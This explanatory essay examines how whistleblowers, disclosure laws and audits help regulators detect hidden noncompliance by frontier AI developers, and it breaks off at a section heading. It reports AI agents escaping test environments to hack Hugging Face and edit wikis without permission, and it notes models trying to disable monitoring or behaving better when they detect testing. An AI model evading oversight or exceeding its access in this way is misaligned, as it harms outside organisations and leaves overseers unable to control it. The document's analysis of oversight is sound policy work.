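# Whistleblowing as a way for regulators to detect hidden noncompliance in AI companies

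## What a regulator needs to know about an AI developer, and who knows it

Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing or danger by someone whose work gives them access to facts that outsiders lack. It matters to AI regulation because the newer AI laws govern conduct inside companies, where regulators are not present to observe it. These laws cover how a developer tests a model, uses it before release, secures it, and responds when something goes wrong.

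Suppose an AI developer has published a safety framework, a document that says how it assesses and limits serious risks. The framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can break into more than two of ten simulated company networks unaided. The next model breaks into five. The developer releases it without the safeguards, and the risk summary on its website says that the model passed. The dozen engineers and managers who ran the test or read the results know that it failed, but nobody outside the company does. The summary came out on time and under the right headings, so its form would not reveal the problem. A customer could run a similar test on ten simulated networks, but would not know which networks or settings the developer used, so a different score would prove little.

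### What the laws require

The relevant laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents (a short list of serious events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed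 in July 2026 with a law that also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

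Breaking any of these duties, including a promise in the company's own framework, is noncompliance. The developer in the invented case would violate SB 53 twice, by ignoring its framework and by misdescribing the result.

### Who can see whether a developer complies

Anyone can check online whether a developer has met some of these duties. Once the model is on sale, people who use or test it can see whether the developer has met others. For the rest, the only evidence is inside the company.

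| Duty | Anyone can see | Users and testers of a released model can see | Only insiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether the document is online | Whether the product has the safeguards that the document promises | Whether staff ran the promised tests and acted on the results |
| Publish risk summaries with each new model | Whether a summary came out by the release date | Whether the model behaves roughly as described | Which results the summary leaves out |
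| Assess the risks of internal use | Nothing | Nothing | What the models do inside the company, and what the assessment found |
| Report critical safety incidents | Incidents that do damage in public view | Some faults in the product | Whether staff discovered an incident, and when |
| Keep unreleased models secure | A theft that comes to light | Nothing | Lapses that nobody has exploited yet |

Training decisions also belong in the last column. If managers see a worrying result halfway through training and continue anyway, customers will never find evidence of that decision.

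The penalty clause of SB 53 lists four violations: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. The public can spot a missing document, but for the other three, the state Attorney General, who alone may sue, will usually need facts from inside the company. Even the deadline for an incident report depends on such facts. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident, and New York gives 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Only the developer's own staff can say when either period began. A regulator who has received no incident reports can't tell whether there were no incidents or someone decided not to report them.

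### Error, dispute, concealment and lawful danger

A false "passed" on a website can have several explanations, and they need different remedies.

A false summary may be an honest error. Suppose the script that counted the break-ins dropped three of them because those runs hit a time limit. Everyone at the company then believes the summary, so nobody knows there is anything to report. A second look at the raw data, by a colleague or an auditor, would fix the error. SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

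Or the staff may disagree about what a vague rule means. Suppose the framework gave no number and promised safeguards for a model that can "reliably" break into networks. If the model succeeds five times out of ten, some of the dozen say that is reliable, the managers say it isn't, and the summary follows the managers. Such disputes are likely because the developers write the frameworks. Under SB 53, a company must describe how it "approaches" its risk thresholds. Under the New York text, it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may leave a little less room for vagueness. The remedy is a more precise rule, or a regulator who tells the company how it interprets the existing one.

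The original case is one of willful concealment. People at the company know that the model failed and what the framework requires, and they hide the violation from the regulator through silence, false statements or selective records. A more precise rule would not help, because they are already breaking a clear one. A second review may not help either if the company chooses which records the auditor sees. The regulator needs the original results or someone who saw them.

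A developer can also create danger without breaking any law. Suppose the framework never mentioned network intrusion. The engineers watch the model break into five networks and think it reckless to sell, but they can't point to any duty the company has breached. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert study for the state's governor, gave a related example: a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy takes a clear risk and may still break no law. SB 53 closed that gap about three months later, but only for large developers and only for what their frameworks promise. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework. The remedy for such dangers is to protect employees who warn of them even when no law has been broken, as SB 53 does for some employees and some dangers, and in the longer run to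 improve the law.

The first three look identical to the regulator, who sees the same web page each time. An employee can also get it wrong. An engineer who saw the score of five but missed the later argument about what "reliably" means could, in good faith, report a dispute as a cover-up.

### Four routes to the regulator

A regulator can learn what happened in four ways. The company can disclose it, an auditor or inspector can go and look, somebody outside can come across the evidence, or an insider can report it. ("Insider" here includes contractors as well as employees.)

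Europe's first enforcement case has so far relied mostly on information from the companies themselves. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, left its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The outside victims of these incidents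 had their own reasons to ask questions, but a failed test has no victim to do so.

The AI Office can also inspect a model by demanding access and evaluating it, although the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, with the stronger powers in reserve. Dialogue is a sensible way to deal with errors and vague rules, but a weak way to deal with concealment, because it relies on the people who are hiding something. Inspection is limited because somebody has to decide what to inspect. In the invented case, an official could ask for the raw results of the intrusion test and have the answer in an afternoon, but would first need a reason to pick that test out of the hundreds that a developer runs.

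Members of the public can also report problems. California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which they and developers can report critical safety incidents, though it is only required to review the developers' reports. The EU runs separate channels for outsiders and insiders. Members of the public must give their names and contact details when they complain, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider can stay anonymous, even while answering follow-up questions through the inbox in the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They include shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees and contractors (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission says it has the insider channel because some violations "might otherwise go undetected".

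### Whistleblowing, leaking and dissent

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or a person in the company with the authority to fix the problem. A tip is a report that an authority or an internal reporting channel has received.

Leaking to the press differs from reporting to a regulator, because a newspaper can't compel the company to produce the rest of the file, and the company learns of the leak no later than the regulator does. Leaks can still be very informative. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an internal Meta document, leaked to Reuters, that permitted the company's chatbot to have "romantic" chats with children. Other outlets had already reported similar behaviour, but outsiders had taken it for a glitch. The document showed that it wasn't an error, because Meta's legal,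 public policy and engineering staff had approved a policy allowing it.

Many leakers are commonly called whistleblowers, and the distinction is not always clear. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), a law-review article, discusses Christopher Wylie, who told the press how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and federal inquiries followed, so a press story can eventually reach a regulator. Still, the law tends to treat leaking and whistleblowing differently. For example, journalists are not among the recipients to whom SB 53 says a covered employee may safely report.

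Whistleblowing differs from ordinary dissent. An engineer who argues in a meeting that two networks out of ten is too generous a limit is dissenting, but becomes a whistleblower by telling the head of compliance that the published summary is false, even if no regulator hears about it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal process for such reports and to share them with the company's officers and directors every quarter, but it does not require the company to pass them on to the state. An internal report may well get the problem fixed, but it does not by itself raise the detection probability, which is the chance that the regulator learns of a given violation.

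### Why outsiders know so little

Economists call a gap like this information asymmetry, in which one side knows facts that the other side needs and has no good way to check. Most regulated industries have some of it. Bommasani and colleagues cite energy companies, which did not fully share their own climate research with policymakers. For AI, they cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for what the developers did to reduce them. Those scores predate the duties described above and may have improved since, but they give an idea of how much companies disclose voluntarily.

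Part of the trouble is that AI changes quickly, so an official who learned last year what a good test looks like may be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in the wrong policy if they make rules too early and leave the public exposed if they make them too late.

Expertise is scarce as well, and the companies employ much of it. For example, one writer of that same Carnegie report has since gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though another writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that a study by the group Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers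 alone can't fully understand the risks of their own models. Whistleblowers therefore can't alert regulators to risks that nobody at the company has noticed.

Legal protection for trade secrets widens the gap. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security if it keeps the full version for five years and describes what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. Redaction is reasonable in some cases, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors. But secrecy was an obstacle even before the present laws. Katyal complained that courts too often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that had helped to convict them, and proposed whistleblowing as one way around this.

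The widest gap in what regulators know concerns models that a company uses itself before selling them. SB 53 requires public risk summaries only for models that a developer deploys, which means making them available to a third party, so a model that only employees use requires none. Instead, the developer writes a confidential summary for the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents of summer 2026 at all. A developer could have its most capable model working on its own code for months, and the people who knew how that was going would all be its employees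 or contractors.

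## What companies must disclose, and how a violation stays hidden

California gets most of its information about a frontier developer from the developer itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, works mainly by requiring companies to publish certain information about themselves or send it to a regulator. Under the final text, the company makes its own judgement at almost every step, and a violation can go undetected at any of them.

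### Who the law covers

Under SB 53, anyone who starts a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer, even before the model is finished. The count includes any later training that adjusts the finished model. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A company's revenue appears in its accounts and tax filings, but the number of operations used to train a model is recorded in the company's own logs. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations also looks much like one trained with slightly more. This hardly matters for the best-known developers, but a newcomer near the threshold could undercount its operations and escape the law's requirements without anyone outside the company noticing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates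 to these definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover.

### The safety framework

A large developer's safety framework must address ten topics. They include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The company must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

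Most of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer could expect its model to cause $200 million in damage and have no duty under SB 53 to mention it.

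Within those limits the company writes its own rules. It has a reason to write them loosely, since critics can't hold it to a promise of "appropriate" safeguards the way they could to a number. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators dropped two stricter requirements from earlier drafts. Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year.

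Because companies have 30 days to publish changes, the text also appears to let a company whose new model crossed a threshold raise the threshold, release the model, and disclose the change almost a month later. The company would have to justify the change, which might be embarrassing, but it might not have broken the law.

### Model reports and internal-use summaries

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

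The company decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, and it explains how it decides in its framework. It also chooses the wording. Suppose a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5 of 300 test runs. The company could write that "the model almost always respected monitoring", which fairly describes 295 runs but leaves out what happened in the other five. Whether that sentence is misleading enough to break the law depends on how serious those five were, which a reader of the summary can't know.

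A large developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This secrecy has much the same justification as redaction, but it prevents journalists and outside researchers from checking what the company told the state against what else they know. Most of the company's own engineers may also be unable to make that comparison.

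### Incident reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be short, but the state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially.

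SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

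If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first definition until somebody got hurt. Only the last definition covers near misses, and the company does not have to report one if it decides that the model didn't really deceive anyone, that the test was designed to provoke the deception, or that the catastrophic risk didn't materially increase.

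The law also doesn't define "discovering". The 15 days might start when an engineer sees something odd in a log, or when the company's lawyers conclude that the event fits the definition, which could be weeks later.

Nobody outside the state government can easily check whether a company has reported an incident. Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law, and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. An engineer who witnessed an incident might therefore be unable to find out whether the company reported it.

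### False statements and the penalty

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers reasonable statements made in good faith.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that barely qualifies as large, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

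Other jurisdictions have changed some of these details. For the EU, the table below lists the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers of the most capable models can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rules | Main differences from SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds. |
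| Illinois's law | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. |
| EU code of practice | Deadlines for a first incident report run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. |

New York's rule makes it harder for a company to say it was still investigating. But in all four places, the company is the first to judge whether an event must be disclosed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

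In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem well before that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the technical report OpenAI released in August. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff who investigated it decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

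California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as saying it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs.

It is hard to say when OpenAI "discovered" the problem. A team knew something in May, the on-call staff knew something in June, and the company says it learned of the attack in July. If a 15-day deadline had applied, lawyers could have argued that it started in any of those months.

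No such deadline applied. The state said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is consistent with the law's definitions, since no deaths or injuries have been reported and damage to one company's servers would be far below $1 billion. Only the fourth definition might have fitted, and it would have required a finding that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor had made a mistake in vetoing an earlier, broader bill.

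OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, in July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it at any time, so we can infer little from the disclosure about what OpenAI does when no outsider knows.

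### The incidents that outsiders revealed

A better test came a few weeks later, when researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had left on a German programming wiki in May and June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). The edits had gone undetected until late August. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before Reuters broke the story at the start of September (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By 5 September, OpenAI had confirmed it and promised to publish, within weeks, a policy on disclosing such events. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets no deadline for reporting an event of this kind, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

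Accounts differ on how long OpenAI kept quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, put it at weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack, partly because someone using OpenAI's internet addresses visited the wiki just before the agents' activity stopped. If that is right, and the activity stopped in June, OpenAI waited more than two months. Mowshowitz adds that the company left the wiki out of what outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could investigate. His inference that OpenAI knew before the attack is plausible, but the visit does not establish who looked at the wiki, what they made of it, or whether they told anyone senior.

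The next disclosure also came from an organisation's own investigation. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits on its sites and failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). The foundation said it "believes" that OpenAI operated the agents, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026).

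Then, in the November complaint, the Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had heard about only a handful of incidents. The complaint's opening pages don't explain how serious the 80 were, and many may have been trivial. The state alleges that it can't find out, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment and had no reply to report at publication (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. But the state's lawyers had the power to demand documents and were working on an incident that everyone knew about, and by their account they still could not get a full list.

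Other American disclosure laws would not have filled the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that companies must report some data breaches, and that publicly traded ones must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. No general law requires a developer to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if that behaviour has not yet caused concrete harm.

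### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

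The proposal would have closed the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. But OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The German wiki incident probably would not have qualified, since editing a wiki does not ordinarily involve either. When OpenAI made the proposal, the public had not yet heard of the wiki incident, but some people at OpenAI had, if Mowshowitz is right.

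Even under a wider definition, the developer would make the first decision about reporting. More events would have a legal reporting deadline, so staying silent about them would be noncompliance, but the state could still be unaware that they had happened.

### The missing risk tiers

The second case concerns public documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

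In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers. If a court agreed with the allegation and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

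OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that had been in the news all summer.

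The system cards clearly omit the tiers, but there are several possible explanations. OpenAI may never have assigned them, in which case it seems to have broken a promise in its framework. It may have assigned them and left them out, which raises the question of whether the published summaries were complete enough. Or it may have done equivalent work under other headings, in which case the dispute is about what the framework means. Readers can't tell from the system cards which explanation is right, but an employee who worked on the assessments probably could.

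Public scrutiny is better at catching missing disclosures than false ones. The Midas Project needed no inside information to make its case, because it compared a list of promises with a list of publications and found a gap. If a developer printed "loss of control: tier 1" in every system card without doing the assessment, the documents would match the framework and a watchdog would find nothing to complain about. Nobody has accused OpenAI of this.

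### When silence gives bad news away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that people with bad news will often reveal it voluntarily. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone knows that every developer has a score. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but can't publish a false one.

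If every developer stays silent, the public will assume that each is average, at 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they have published, the public knows that the silent ones are below 50, and assumes an average of 25. Now the developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing. The same reasoning lowers the assumed average to 12.5, and so on, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI companies, a regulator could treat silence as evidence of a low score.

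Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why voluntary disclosure can fail to reveal bad results. Suppose 25 of 100 developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Any of the other 75 with a bad score can withhold it and be mistaken for one of the 25.

The unravelling stops at a score of about 33. The 50 developers above it publish. The 25 below it, which average about 17, stay silent, and so do the 25 that never ran the test, which would have averaged 50. The silent group therefore averages about 33, so the public assumes a score of about 33 for each silent developer. A developer with a 30 does slightly better by staying silent, and one with a 40 does better by publishing. The public can't tell which silent developers are hiding a low score and which never ran the test.

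More generally, let *p* be the share of developers that have a score, and let *t* be the cutoff, measured from 0 to 1. At the cutoff, publishing and silence are equally good, so *t* must equal the average score of the silent group:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

which gives

*t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*

When 75 in 100 developers have a score (*p* = 0.75), those scoring below about 33 out of 100 stay silent. As *p* approaches 1, this cutoff falls to zero and full unravelling returns. If only 10 in 100 have a score, the cutoff is about 49, so nearly every developer with a below-average score hides it. Only about 5 of the 95 silent developers are then hiding a score, so the public learns almost nothing from silence.

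SB 53's model reports resemble the case that Grossman and Milgrom described. A large developer has to publish its assessment results with each release, so everybody knows that results should exist, and a gap looks suspicious. The Midas Project relied on this. Incident reports are closer to Dye's case. In a given month a developer may well have had no critical safety incident, so a regulator who hears nothing has no particular reason to worry. Making the report compulsory doesn't change this by itself. A company that hides an incident still looks like one that had none, so the rule deters hiding only if the company fears that somebody will find out.

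Both arguments also assume that companies can't lie. A developer willing to publish a false score doesn't need to stay silent. SB 53's ban on false statements makes lying riskier, but only if the truth might come out.

### Why written statements still matter

The best argument for mandated disclosure is that it makes concealment provable later. In the invented example, the developer's model broke into five networks when its framework allowed two. Without SB 53, an engineer there could complain that the company was reckless, and the company could answer that reasonable people disagree about risk. With SB 53, the company has published both the limit of two and a summary listing the result as "passed". Anyone who obtains the test results can compare them with the framework and the summary. An investigator should also be able to get the full versions because of the five-year rule for redacted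 documents.

Requiring written statements may also deter some people from lying. A manager who would keep quiet about a failed test may be less willing to sign a statement that the model passed.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how a company's public statements can be used in court, though its caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI had said nothing about its oversight, the state could still have argued that the tests were dangerous, but it would have had less to support a charge of deception. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, could also act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems, according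 to Merken and Scarcella.

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future laws, by trusting companies to report on themselves and giving government the means to check. They think California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Dye's argument suggests that the state could improve the law by requiring each large developer to declare every quarter, over a named officer's signature, either that it had no critical safety incidents or that it has reported them all. A company hiding an incident would then have to make a false statement, and an employee who knew about the incident could recognise the statement as false if it was public or available to staff. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer can conceal an incident simply by not reporting it.

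## What outside auditors and testers can see

If a developer stays silent about an incident, an external audit might still reveal it. An external audit is a check of a company's conduct or claims by an outside party, using access that the company or the law grants. In AI, researchers do much of this work. The best-known group is METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. METR does not see itself as an auditor, as Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, but it shares an auditor's basic problem of needing a company's help to judge that company.

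### Who decides what an auditor sees

Someone has to choose and pay the auditor, set the audit's scope, and decide what the auditor may see and publish. A company that makes all these decisions can hide a violation without lying to the auditor.

The hypothetical developer whose model broke into five simulated networks when its framework allowed two could keep that result out of the public audit report in several ways. It could hire a firm known for asking few questions, or limit the audit to whether the framework is well written, excluding whether the developer followed it. It could hand over 299 of its 300 test records and withhold the one showing the violation. It could also give the auditor full access, then remove the result from the public version as a trade secret.

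A missing record is especially hard to catch. Suppose the auditor has time to check 30 of the 300 tests, chosen at random. If the list is complete, the auditor has a 10 percent chance of picking a single hidden failure, and about a 41 percent chance of picking at least one of five. But if the company leaves the failures off the list, the chance is zero, however many of the listed tests the auditor checks. Sampling therefore works fairly well for finding widespread sloppiness but poorly for finding a single test that somebody wants to hide.

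How much an auditor can check also depends on the kind of access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that putting questions to a model and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also be able to examine the model's internals and see documents about how the company built and tested it.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can check | What the company can still hide |
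| --- | --- | --- |
| The released model, through the interface that customers use | Whether the product behaves as described | Unreleased models, and the company's own test results |
| The model's internals, such as its weights | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | What staff knew, and whether employees use a different version |
| Documents and logs | Whether staff ran the promised tests and reported them accurately | Any records it leaves out |
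| Interviews with staff | How managers made a decision, and which other records exist | Whatever the interviewees don't know or are afraid to mention |

### When the audited company pays

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from audits of air and water pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it.

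Under the new system, each plant got an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Technicians then went back to a random sample of the plants and measured again. In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to Duflo and colleagues. So at least 52 of every 100 plants exceeded the limit but were reported as compliant. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments.

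Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, which suggests that the problem was the arrangement rather than a few dishonest auditors. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

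The trial changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a developer's judgement that a model is safe, because the regulator has set a numerical limit and a technician can return the next week with the same instrument.

Still, the old Gujarat system resembles the one Illinois has adopted for AI, where large developers must hire their own auditors from 2028. If an auditor's next contract depends on the developer, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by paying someone else to repeat a random sample of their tests.

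### Testers who didn't need permission

Outsiders can sometimes expose a company that gives them no access. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars while driving them on ordinary American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens that had passed a standard laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit.

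Volkswagen programmed its cars to run their emissions controls in full only when they were on a laboratory test bench. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software detected tests using signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure.

Sixteen months passed between the engineers' report and Volkswagen's admission. The company first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions from superiors, told the regulators that the cars behaved differently on a test bench, according to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 plea agreement. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception about two weeks later. The employee had helped show that the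 pollution outsiders discovered was deliberate.

The engineers could do this because anyone can get a car, and because the law specified a number that they could check with their own instruments. People who test released AI models have some of the same freedom. They can sign up as ordinary customers, which guards against a company giving known testers a better-behaved version. They may still see unusually good behaviour if the model detects that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment. Outsiders cannot sign up for a model that the developer uses only internally, so they need an invitation to test it.

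### Six days at OpenAI

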